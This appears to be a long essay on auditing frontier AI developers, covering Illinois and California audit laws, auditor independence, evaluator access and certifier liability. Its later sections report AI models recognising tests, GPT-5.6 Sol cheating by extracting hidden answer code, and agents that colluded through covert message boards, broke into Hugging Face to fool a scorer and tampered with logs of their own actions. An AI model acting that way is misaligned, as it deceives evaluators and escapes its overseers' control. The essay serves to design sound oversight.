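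Financial auditors come every year and know how to check whether employees follow written procedures. They could hire people who understand models, but their other business with developers is a harder problem. Langenbucher cites a report that PwC is further along than other large accounting firms in offering AI audits. In May 2024, PwC became the first reseller of OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise. Deloitte announced in October 2025 that it would give Anthropic's Claude to about 470,000 employees. A firm that sells a developer's product, or has built its own work around it, has a reason to hope the product is safe.

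Specialist evaluators have the skills that accountants lack. METR, for example, is a non-profit that measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own. It takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free use of their models. An evaluator that takes no fee still depends on developers for access, which they can refuse after a harsh report.

An accredited certifier has power where the law forbids selling a product without its certificate. It can also act before each model is released. However, accreditation doesn't give a certifier expertise in AI, and an existing body, such as one that inspects lifts, would have to compete with developers to hire engineers. The law would also have to require a certificate before a developer used a powerful model widely inside the company, since some of the danger arises there.

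Liability insurers have a direct interest in preventing harm to third parties, because they pay the claims. From the 1860s the Hartford Steam Boiler company inspected the boilers it insured, and boilers exploded often enough for its inspectors to learn what to look for. Insurers have no comparable record of AI catastrophes to learn from. A policy limit also caps what an insurer can lose, much as bankruptcy does for a developer. Insurers can also decline to cover the risk, and in January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI.

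Langenbucher sorts the organisations that offer to check AI systems into three groups, according to what keeps them honest. Established professionals, such as accountants and lawyers, bring a reputation earned in other work, and auditors are also licensed and supervised. New specialist firms have little reputation or public oversight. For public bodies and publicly accredited firms, the main discipline is accreditation and continuing supervision, though they can also lose their reputation or face lawsuits. Underwriters and insurers fall outside the three groups because they do not sell checks on compliance with AI rules.

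Langenbucher points out that an auditor's licence attests to general fitness to perform audits, while a certifier's accreditation under the EU's AI Act is tied to the particular rules it checks. A bank that uses AI to decide on loans could ask its usual auditor to test for discrimination, or ask an accredited body to certify the system against the Act. The kind of accreditation matters for frontier AI because an accounting licence doesn't show that a firm can tell whether a model would help someone make a nerve agent.

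The best gatekeeper for the technical work is probably a specialist evaluator accredited by the state. The developer would need the evaluator's approval before release or wide internal use. An annual auditor could also check the company's procedures. No law yet creates this combination for frontier models, though several contain parts of it.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The governor signed the law on 6 July 2026. It covers the same large developers as California's SB 53 and largely follows the California and New York laws apart from the audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) compares the audit duty with audit duties in the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, and in a South Carolina law on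 online services for children.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The audit covers the developer's internal controls and its compliance with its framework and publication duties. The developer chooses the auditor and pays it. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result.

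The Act lets the auditor see everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. But the developer may require the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises, and may restrict copying and even note-taking. These restrictions could make it harder for the auditor to defend a critical finding later.

The auditor's report must describe any material departures from the rules, the method of the audit and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency also receive a redacted copy, and the same redactions apply if they ask to see the report. The permitted redactions are much like California's, so the developer partly decides what its supervisor can read.

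An unfavorable audit report does not stop a release. It may help the attorney general seek a penalty against a developer that breaks its own framework, of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer that has no audit faces the same penalties. The Act sets no penalty for an auditor that signs a careless report, and it gives injured outsiders no right to sue over a violation.

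Who will audit AI developers under the Illinois law is unclear. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, complain that the law "describes a profession that does not exist". Representative Didech was less worried. In Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, he cites a growing number of small specialist firms, as well as the large international accounting firms.

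Didech is right that some firms are willing to take the job. But the Act requires them to follow generally accepted auditing standards, and accountants' standards for examining matters other than accounts offer little help in judging whether a safeguard against biological weapons is adequate. The Act also lets a firm show competence through its experience of employing or contracting with technical experts, so a large accounting firm could qualify by hiring the specialists as consultants. That may be the most realistic arrangement for 2028.

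### California's register of auditors

In September 2026, California instead regulated auditors through AB 1405, without requiring frontier developers to hire them. The law creates a public register of auditors, and from 1 January 2029 nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. A covered audit is one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). A developer that voluntarily hired someone to check its compliance with SB 53 would therefore probably need a registered auditor. Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic organization, supported AB 1405 and its companion bill, SB 813.

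Registration proves little about an auditor's competence. An applicant supplies its business details, its certifications, a description of up to 500 words and an account of the standards it applies. The state must tell readers that registration is not an endorsement. The register is useful mainly because people can report an auditor's misconduct and the state can remove the auditor after giving it a chance to respond. Checking an auditor's skill requires accreditation and inspection, which the register does not provide.

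AB 1405 has more detailed independence rules than the Illinois law. An auditor may not examine a system that it materially helped to design or operate. It may not assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, worked for the audited company in a position with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. It must also disclose what it did not examine and where it lacked access. Licensed accountants may follow their profession's rules instead.

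The legislature weakened the rule on auditors taking jobs with the companies they audit. An earlier draft barred them from doing so for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars the people doing the audit from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on it, so an evaluator could sign a favourable report and apply to the developer a few days later. Because a few developers in this field pay very high salaries, a future job may tempt an evaluator more than the audit fee.

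The cost of the register could also drive away small firms. The agency that will run it expected to spend $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). That estimate was for an earlier version of the bill. If the final version cost the same, fees covered the whole amount and 50 auditors registered, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. That might be a significant expense for a non-profit with twenty employees, though it would hardly matter to PwC.

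### Notified bodies in the European Union

European product law has long relied on notified bodies, organizations that a member state designates to check products against EU rules. The AI Act uses them for some high-risk systems. If a medical device already needs an outside check, the body that performs it will also check the AI inside. For most other high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications or judging creditworthiness, the supplier may assess its own system. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

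Member states were still designating the bodies when Langenbucher wrote in May 2026. She expected Germany to use private firms, with the inspection company TÜV a likely candidate, and France to use public bodies such as its national testing laboratory.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Developers must document, evaluate and secure them, but need no certificate from a notified body or any other outsider before release. A hospital's diagnostic device may therefore need a certificate even though the frontier model it is built on does not. The European Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, but it does so as a supervisor after the model is on the market.

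The code of practice comes closer to creating a gatekeeper. Developers that sign it agree to have independent outside evaluators test models with systemic risk. But they may skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched and found no qualified evaluator. The second exception is understandable while evaluators are scarce, but it gives developers little reason to help new ones get started.

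### The promises of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 six American developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, promised outside checks by signing the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord's four layers of controls and audits. The company monitors its models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent committee of the board oversees the results.

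National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the accord carries no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise it. The accord also doesn't specify who the auditors will be or what they must test. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a giant loophole in the deal and asks who audits the AI auditors. Her question is fair, though she runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain from stricter rules.

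Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the signatories have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have the board committee meet by the January date. The auditor may therefore start work a month before there are agreed standards to audit against. If the developers write those standards without the auditors, they will have chosen both their auditor and the criteria for the audit.

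Anthropic and OpenAI made a more unusual promise to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to this in a 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same. The dates announced for the accord do not apply to this promise.

Embedded evaluators could see problems that an annual auditor would miss, such as staff ignoring a warning during training. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, has long stationed examiners inside the largest American banks for a similar reason. But the regulator employs those examiners, and the bank cannot remove them. An evaluator invited by a developer lacks that protection unless a contract or statute provides it.

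### Who selects and pays

In Illinois, in California and under the accord, the developer selects the auditor and pays it. The Illinois ban on fees that depend on the result addresses only the crudest form of pressure. Suppose an audit earns a profit of $1 million and a satisfied developer would keep the same auditor for another five years. A critical report would then cost the auditor

5 × $1 million = $5 million

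in future profit, although this year's fee is fixed. Guha and colleagues call the independence and accuracy of outside auditors notoriously difficult to trust, but they also think that no government agency is currently equipped to audit AI itself.

The best evidence on whether changing how gatekeepers are paid helps comes from Gujarat, India. Plants there with a high potential to pollute had to submit a yearly report from an outside environmental auditor, whom they chose and paid. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator and 473 plants. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the plants to a new system and left the rest under the existing one.

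Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. The fee was high enough to cover proper measurements. Other technicians soon repeated the readings at some of the plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, or fine dust, when the true figure was 59 percent. Many of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully on plants that had not hired them, so lack of skill cannot explain the false reports.

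Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations compared with the others, and the worst polluters accounted for most of the reduction. The regulator tended to punish only extreme violations, so honest reports put these plants at the greatest risk of punishment. Gujarat's regulator later adopted random assignment for its audit scheme.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much random assignment would have achieved without the higher fee or the repeat visits. A legislature that copied only the random assignment, the cheapest part, might get weaker results.

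The incentive should work similarly in AI. If a lottery decides next year's assignment, a critical report this year doesn't reduce the auditor's chance of getting work. Repeat checks are also possible, and in one respect easier than in Gujarat, because a second team can run the same test on the same version of a model, whereas a chimney's emissions change by the hour.

Other features of the experiment carry over less well. Gujarat's auditors compared a reading with a legal limit, while an AI evaluator has to decide which dangers to test for and how thoroughly. Two honest evaluators might therefore choose different tests and reach different answers. Gujarat also had hundreds of plants, but there are few frontier developers and few evaluators who can examine them. An evaluator that hopes to sell consulting to a developer, or whose staff hope to work there, will want to please that developer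 even if a lottery matched them.

Developers might also reasonably object that an auditor they didn't choose would see their most valuable secrets, and that an official with the power to pick auditors could use that power against a company the government disliked. Picking the auditor by public lottery from a list of accredited evaluators would reduce the risk of political abuse. The developer could also strike one or two names from the list, as parties to an arbitration often do.

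Paying for audits is a smaller obstacle. Illinois already charges each large developer a share of the cost of administering its AI law. The legislature could add the cost of audits to that charge and let the agency pay the auditors. Every company that must be audited has more than $500 million in annual revenue, so even a $5 million audit would cost it less than 1 percent of a year's revenue.

Congress came close to a similar reform after the financial crisis of 2008. Rating agencies had given high ratings to mortgage securities that later collapsed, and the banks that created the securities had chosen and paid the agencies. In 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for a board that would assign an agency to each such security. The final law required the SEC to study the idea, and the SEC never put it into effect. Langenbucher notes that issuers still pay for their ratings.

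Milder rules would let the developer keep hiring its own auditor but weaken the auditor's incentive to please it. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act moved control of a listed company's auditor from its managers to a committee of the board, and the accord's board committee could do the same job. The EU's Digital Services Act bars a platform from using the same auditor for more than ten years in a row. It also excludes firms that sold the platform certain other services in the year before the audit. These rules would help in Illinois, but they would remove only part of the incentive, since an auditor in its third year could still hope to be rehired for seven more.

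### New York City's bias audits

A city or state can write strict rules on auditor independence and still get very few audits. New York City's Local Law 144 forbids employers to use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. According to Langenbucher, the rules disqualify any auditor who helped develop the tool or has a financial stake in the employer or the vendor. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

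In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for published audits and notices to applicants. They found audits from 18 employers, or about 5 percent, and notices from 13. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because some may not have used automated hiring tools and others may have used them but decided that the law did not apply.

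The city's rules made that decision easy. They cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. A company that says its managers weigh the score along with everything else falls outside the law, and an applicant cannot check whether that is true. The penalties are also small, at $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, although each day counts separately. An employer with unflattering results might reasonably have feared a discrimination suit more than the fine.

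Officials did little to find evaders. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller's office reported on how the city's consumer protection department had enforced the law. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. When the state's auditors tested the city's telephone hotline, three out of four calls about hiring tools went to the wrong place. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

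Illinois uses training computation and revenue to decide which developers need an audit, so a company can't use the easiest way to avoid one, which is to describe its product differently. The state must publish a list of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements, and each of them must post its audit report on its website. Because the list is short, a journalist could check it for missing reports in an afternoon.

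Developers can still make the audit easy to pass by writing a vague framework. The Illinois auditor measures a company against its own framework, so a company that promises to test for biological weapons "where appropriate" gives its auditor almost no grounds for finding a violation.

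## What due diligence on a frontier developer would involve

No court appears to have decided what counts as a reasonable investigation of an AI model, but the judges in *BarChris* and *WorldCom* expected gatekeepers to check claims against original records and to pursue red flags. For an outside evaluator examining a frontier developer, those expectations lead to roughly this procedure:

1. Write down each claim in words that evidence could contradict. "The safeguards are strong" can't fail a test, but "trained testers got past the safeguards in fewer than 1 percent of attempts" can.
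2. Secure access to the model, to the records behind each claim and to the people who made those records. Do this by contract before the work begins, and report any refusal in the opinion.
3. Repeat the tests that matter most to the claims. Choose them without warning the developer, and add some that the developer never ran.
4. Interview safety staff one at a time, with no manager or company lawyer in the room. Ask what worries them most and whether anyone advised against the release.
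5. Follow each red flag until a document or a new test explains it. A manager's word is not enough, since WorldCom's banks got most of their answers from a man who was taking part in the fraud.
6. Keep a record of disagreements, both among the developer's staff and within the review team, with the reasons for the final conclusion.
7. Bring the findings up to date on the day of release. Confirm that the developer is releasing the version the evaluator tested, rerun a few tests and ask about new incidents.
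8. Sign the opinion, qualify it or refuse to give one.

Testable claims are hard to write. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes a good start by dividing its main argument about misalignment (models pursuing aims nobody intended) into eight numbered claims. But no test result could disprove one of these, that catastrophic harm from unknown, pervasive misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". An evaluator would have to ask Anthropic what probability the phrase stands for and which monitoring results support it, and then check those results.

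### What each level of access can support

An evaluator can vouch only for what it was able to examine. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) distinguishes four kinds of access, three of them borrowed from software testing.

| Access | What the evaluator can do | Claims it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send the model requests and read its answers | What a user can get the model to do |
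| Grey-box | Also see some internal workings, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words | How well safeguards resist more sophisticated attacks |
| White-box | See everything inside the model, including its parameters, and retrain it | What a thief could do with a stolen copy; whether internal signals show that the model recognizes a test |
| Outside-the-box | Read code, documents, training data and internal findings | Whether the developer followed its procedures and reported its own tests accurately |

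Black-box access can be too limited even for checking the claims in its row. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) points out that a product's safeguards can hide what the underlying model is able to do. If the model declines to answer a chemistry question, the evaluator cannot tell whether it was able to answer. Testing a version without refusals or filters solves much of this problem. Seeing the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a task, also helps. But to check a claim about the safeguards themselves, an evaluator must test the version that the public will use, so evaluators usually need both versions.

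Developers often limit how many requests an evaluator can send, which leaves it with too little data. If an evaluator makes *n* independent attempts to get past a safeguard and all of them fail, it can be 95 percent confident only that the true success rate is below about

3 / *n*.

Even if a hundred attempts to break a safeguard all fail, it could still let through almost 3 percent of attacks, which is a lot for a product with millions of users. To support a claim that fewer than one in a thousand attacks succeed, the evaluator would need about 3,000 attempts, all failing.

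Developers have good reason to worry that white-box access could lead to theft. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient* describes a compromise in which evaluators can indirectly run any procedure on the model but cannot copy its parameters. This seems a sensible default for the most valuable models.

Few outsiders get this kind of access. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most outside assessments still rely on public information and publicly available products, though meaningful assurance requires non-public information about both the technology and the company. If a law required certification without granting access to that information, the certificates would cover only what is publicly visible about the product.

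### Models that recognize tests

AI models can behave differently when they recognize a test, as Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks its models may recognize tests more consistently than its researchers believe. A model might also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Anthropic is trying to make its tests more realistic, but it admits that its ways of measuring the problem are imperfect.

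Anthropic wrote in the September draft of the prospectus, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, that its models' potential awareness of evaluations "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". Business Today's *‘Resist shutdown, conceal info’* reports another warning from the draft, that a model may develop abilities in training that nobody discovers until they have caused a serious incident after its release.

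According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, by the blogger cheema (2026), Anthropic used white-box tools to test Claude Mythos 5.2 and found signs in 43 percent of the test transcripts that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this influence a choice. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36 percent. cheema complains that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changed Mythos's behaviour.

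The complaint is justified, because the effect of test recognition on behaviour matters more than how often it occurs. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 transcripts show misbehaviour and another 430 show a choice influenced by test recognition. The true rate of misbehaviour is 1 percent if recognition made no difference to it, and 44 percent if recognition suppressed it in all 430. An evaluator that knows only the frequency cannot narrow this range. It would have to compare the tests with records of the model's behaviour in ordinary use, which requires outside-the-box access.

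Good results are also harder to interpret when models can recognise tests. The non-profit evaluator METR (2026) was somewhat reassured that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too. METR might become more worried if later models misbehaved far less, since those models might have learned to avoid detection. METR says that no traditional pre-release evaluation can settle this question without deep access to the developer's internal systems. An evaluator should therefore not certify that a developer has fixed a problem just because the next model passes the old tests.

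### Accountants have rules to apply

If a company ships goods on 30 December and the customer receives them on 3 January, accounting rules determine which year the sale belongs to. Auditing standards specify what evidence the auditor should collect, such as customers' written confirmation of what they owe. Even when auditors disagree about a difficult estimate, they usually agree on what they are estimating.

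AI evaluators often lack the kind of rules that bind auditors. Langenbucher contrasts the two, describing a "state in flux" for AI. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, standards for how developers should work with outside assessors are also at an early stage, and developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information.

The lack of standards makes liability unpredictable for both plaintiffs and AI evaluators. In a lawsuit, neither side may be able to cite an accepted procedure to show whether the evaluator was careful, so the court would probably have to choose between expert witnesses who preferred different tests.

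Langenbucher proposes that gatekeepers publish their testing methods and standards in general form and give each client a short certificate or score. Publication would let other evaluators criticize a method before it became customary. She also wants a body inside the client, similar to a board's audit committee, to help lawyers and engineers understand each other, which would matter when a certificate depends on a phrase like "somewhat likely".

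### Three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's evaluation of Sol in June 2026 shows how much a missing rule can matter. METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. It then fits a curve of roughly this form:

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*),

where *P* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time the task would take a person, and *β* describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

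OpenAI gave METR the final version of Sol, another version without safeguards, and the raw chain of thought. METR caught Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested in the same software setup. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The time horizon then depended on how METR counted the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
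|---|---|---|
| As failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR considered none of these numbers robust. The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the problem to a scale that shows 130 pounds when someone is barefoot and over 3,000 when she puts on boots.

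The formula shows how a change in counting can have such a large effect. For tasks of a single length, with *β* set to 1 for simplicity, it becomes

*h* = *t* × *P* / (1 − *P*).

A model that completes 40 percent of 16-hour tasks without cheating has a time horizon of about 11 hours. If counting the tasks it cheated on as successes raises its pass rate to 90 percent, its time horizon becomes 144 hours.

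How an evaluator scores cheating changes what the result measures. Counting it as failure measures how often the model does the work within the rules, but may underrate a model that could have done the work honestly and took a shortcut. Counting it as success measures how often the model passes by any means, which may interest someone worried about hacking. Excluding it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

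METR still judged, from other test scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI, that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. It therefore did not believe that Sol could fully automate AI research or that it met OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. On 9 July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) made the stronger claim that the model did not reach even the lower threshold, High.

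Had OpenAI needed a signed opinion on that claim, an evaluator with METR's evidence could have drafted one in three ways:

| Opinion | Outline |
|---|---|
| Unqualified | GPT-5.6 Sol has a time horizon of 11.3 hours and does not reach the High threshold for self-improvement. |
| Qualified | Cheating prevented us from measuring the time horizon. Other evidence, including test scores supplied by OpenAI, gives us no reason to believe that the model can fully automate AI research. We give no opinion on the High threshold or on whether the model will behave as intended. |
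| Refused | Cheating prevented us from measuring the model's abilities reliably. We therefore give no opinion on whether it reaches the High threshold. |

The evaluator could not defend the unqualified opinion, because it would be presenting a number it did not trust as fact and using evidence about the Critical threshold to support a claim about High. If Sol later proved far more capable, the evaluator's own notes would be the best evidence against it.

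The refusal is easy to defend, since the measurement did fail, but it leaves the public knowing less than the evaluator does. An evaluator afraid of being sued might refuse whenever a result was difficult. Either the developer would then learn to ignore refusals, or the law would stop most releases.

The qualified opinion is the most useful, but an evaluator could defend it only after rerunning at least some of the tests. OpenAI supplied the scores and wanted to release the model, so relying on them unchecked would repeat the mistake of Drexel, the underwriter in *BarChris*, which accepted management's answers about unfilled orders.

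A statute would also have to specify what a developer may do after receiving a qualified opinion. The SEC generally does not accept annual accounts with a qualified audit opinion, so companies have a strong incentive to fix whatever the auditor objects to. The same rule for AI would currently block the release of almost every frontier model. A legislature could instead allow release if the unresolved question concerns a minor danger, and restrict the model to internal testing if it concerns a catastrophic one.

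METR warned readers not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight. It worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post about the evaluation. METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on non-public information. A gatekeeper that is liable for its opinion would need a legal right to publish it without the developer's approval.

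### What investigators could establish after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Their task in the test was to exploit specified flaws in software. OpenAI later let three outsiders, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both safety organizations, investigate on its premises for six days. They describe their findings and methods in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

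About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The transcripts showed that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, although Hindustan Times describes them as looking for answers to a test. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. Agents often recognized that the attack was outside their task, but the investigators found none that tried to alert a human.

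The investigators read raw chains of thought, traced messages to the agents that wrote them, and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. An outsider who could only send questions to a finished model could not have learned all that they did. They could not question the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack. A law could require developers to preserve such a model for investigators.

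Their experience also shows why an evaluator has to test whether the records it receives are complete. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators reported that these were incomplete, OpenAI ran a broader search and provided 1,196, some of which overlapped with the first set. The investigators then drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript behind each. From this check, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. Auditors do something similar when they pick delivery slips and look for the matching sales in the accounts.

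In about 7 percent of the transcripts, agents had tampered with the record of their own actions, for example by making it appear that they had run a different command. The investigators found only small experiments of this kind, but they could not rule out subtler tampering. An auditor knows that managers may falsify a ledger, but an AI evaluator also has to consider that the model under examination may have altered the evidence, and therefore needs logs stored where the model cannot reach them.

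The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of them. Sol made errors that went unnoticed for some time. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack had also been running on Sol, and Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they might not have detected deliberate deception in its analysis. An evaluator that expects to defend its work in court should also use a model from a different developer and have people check a random sample of the results.

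The investigation's scope was narrow. OpenAI set the dates and agreed with the investigators on seven questions, which did not cover how well its safeguards had worked, how far the breach extended or whether its planned fixes would help. A full investigation would also examine how training produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR estimates that this could take weeks or months.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators say that, except where noted, nothing important to their conclusions was missing. They took no payment, but they admit that a wish not to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future influenced some drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their findings. A gatekeeper with a statutory right of access would have less reason to worry about future invitations.

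The dates show how hard it is to keep an opinion current. OpenAI published its system card for GPT-5.6 on 9 July, one day after the agents had set up their main message board, but did not disclose its agents' role until 21 July. An evaluator who asked the managers about new incidents on the day of release would probably have heard nothing about the board. But OpenAI later said that agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May, so an evaluator who read training logs in June might have noticed the practice.

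### Signs of a failed review

A review may have failed if its title implies more than its tests covered. METR mainly examined what Sol could do and paid less attention to whether it would behave as intended. A developer would be misusing such work if it cited it as proof that its model was "independently verified as safe". The public tends to read more into a certificate than it covers, so an evaluator should state the limits in the opening sentence.

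Another warning sign is that the developer chose the tests. Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the federal centre where developers voluntarily submit models for testing, complained to the Associated Press that the companies were drawing up their own auditing standards, Hindustan Times reports. A developer's suggestions can be useful, since its staff know the model best, but the opinion should identify who chose each test and list any that the evaluator wanted to run but could not.

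Findings can also be out of date by the time a model is released. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 six days later, and CBS News reports that the company has warned that new models could develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. An opinion should name the version tested and lapse when the developer changes the model, its safeguards or the tools it can use. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends continuous evaluation, which would make this practical because an evaluator who already knows the company would have less to repeat for each release.

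A gatekeeper's opinion that lists no open questions deserves suspicion, because METR and the Hugging Face investigators had unusually good access and still finished with important questions unanswered.

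## When injured outsiders can sue a certifier

Section 11 gives share buyers the right to sue an expert who signed part of a prospectus. Someone hurt by a product has no similar statutory right against the body that approved it, and must rely on ordinary tort law. No court appears to have decided such a case against an AI evaluator. The nearest decisions concern accountants, a testing laboratory, a magazine, ship inspectors and a certifier of breast implants.

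### Lost money

The leading American case on financial loss is *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche*, decided by the New York Court of Appeals in 1931. Fred Stern & Co. imported rubber with borrowed money. In February 1924 its accountants, Touche, Niven & Co., certified a balance sheet that showed a net worth of about $1.07 million, and supplied 32 signed copies. The company was actually insolvent. After a junior accountant had brought the ledger up to date, a company employee had added $706,843 of fictitious sales in his own handwriting. The 17 invoices behind the entry had no shipping numbers, which would have given anyone who looked at them reason to ask questions.

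Ultramares, a finance company, refused to lend to Stern without a certified balance sheet. It received a copy certified by Stern's auditor, Touche, made a series of loans and lost money when Stern went bankrupt in January 1925. A jury awarded it $187,576. Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo accepted that the audit was negligent, but his court rejected the award. He wrote that if accountants owed a duty of care to everyone who might read a balance sheet, one slip could make them liable "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Touche knew that Stern would show copies to lenders, but not which lenders or how much they would lend. Cardozo left accountants liable to such lenders for fraud, which includes claiming knowledge they do not have.

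In 1922 the same court had let a buyer of beans recover from a public weigher who certified the wrong weight. The seller had ordered the weighing, but the weigher sent the buyer a copy of the certificate and knew the buyer would pay according to it. The weigher could therefore foresee who would lose money from an error, and roughly how much.

Courts have argued over Cardozo's rule ever since, as the California Supreme Court acknowledged in *Bily v. Arthur Young & Company* (1992). Many now follow section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of American case law by a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under that section, a professional who carelessly gives false information is liable for financial loss only to people he intends to guide, or knows his client intends to guide, in a particular kind of transaction.

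An evaluator that posts a safety report on a model online knows that many businesses will read it, but not which ones. A bank that chose the model because of the report and lost money would probably have no claim against the evaluator. The bank would have a much stronger case if the developer had ordered the report to win that bank's business and told the evaluator so.

### Physical injury

American courts are more generous to people with bodily injuries. In 1916 Cardozo held Buick liable to a driver hurt when a defective wheel collapsed, even though he had bought the car from a dealer. In *Ultramares* Cardozo distinguished a dangerous object from careless words. A product certifier falls between the two because it issues only words, but those words concern an object that may injure someone.

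In 1963, Allen Hempstead was helping to fight a fire in a Virginia apartment building when the extinguisher a co-worker was using exploded and injured him. He sued the manufacturer and Underwriters' Laboratories, a non-profit testing organization sponsored by fire insurers. The laboratory had approved the design, and its label read "Inspected". The laboratory had no contract with Hempstead or his employer.

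The judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware's *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher Corporation* (1967) found no earlier decision on the liability of a testing company. He turned to section 324A of the Restatement, which concerns people who take on work for a client that they should recognize as necessary to protect others or their property. If they do the work carelessly, they are liable for the resulting physical harm when at least one of these conditions holds:

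- Their carelessness increased the risk of harm.
- They had taken over a duty that the client owed to the injured person.
- The harm happened because the client or the injured person relied on their work.

The judge applied the condition about increased risk, reasoning that a careless approval left Hempstead in more danger than a careful examination would have. The county's fire code also allowed officials to accept an extinguisher because the laboratory had listed it, so the listing helped the manufacturer sell to the building. The judge did not require Hempstead to show that he had read the label.

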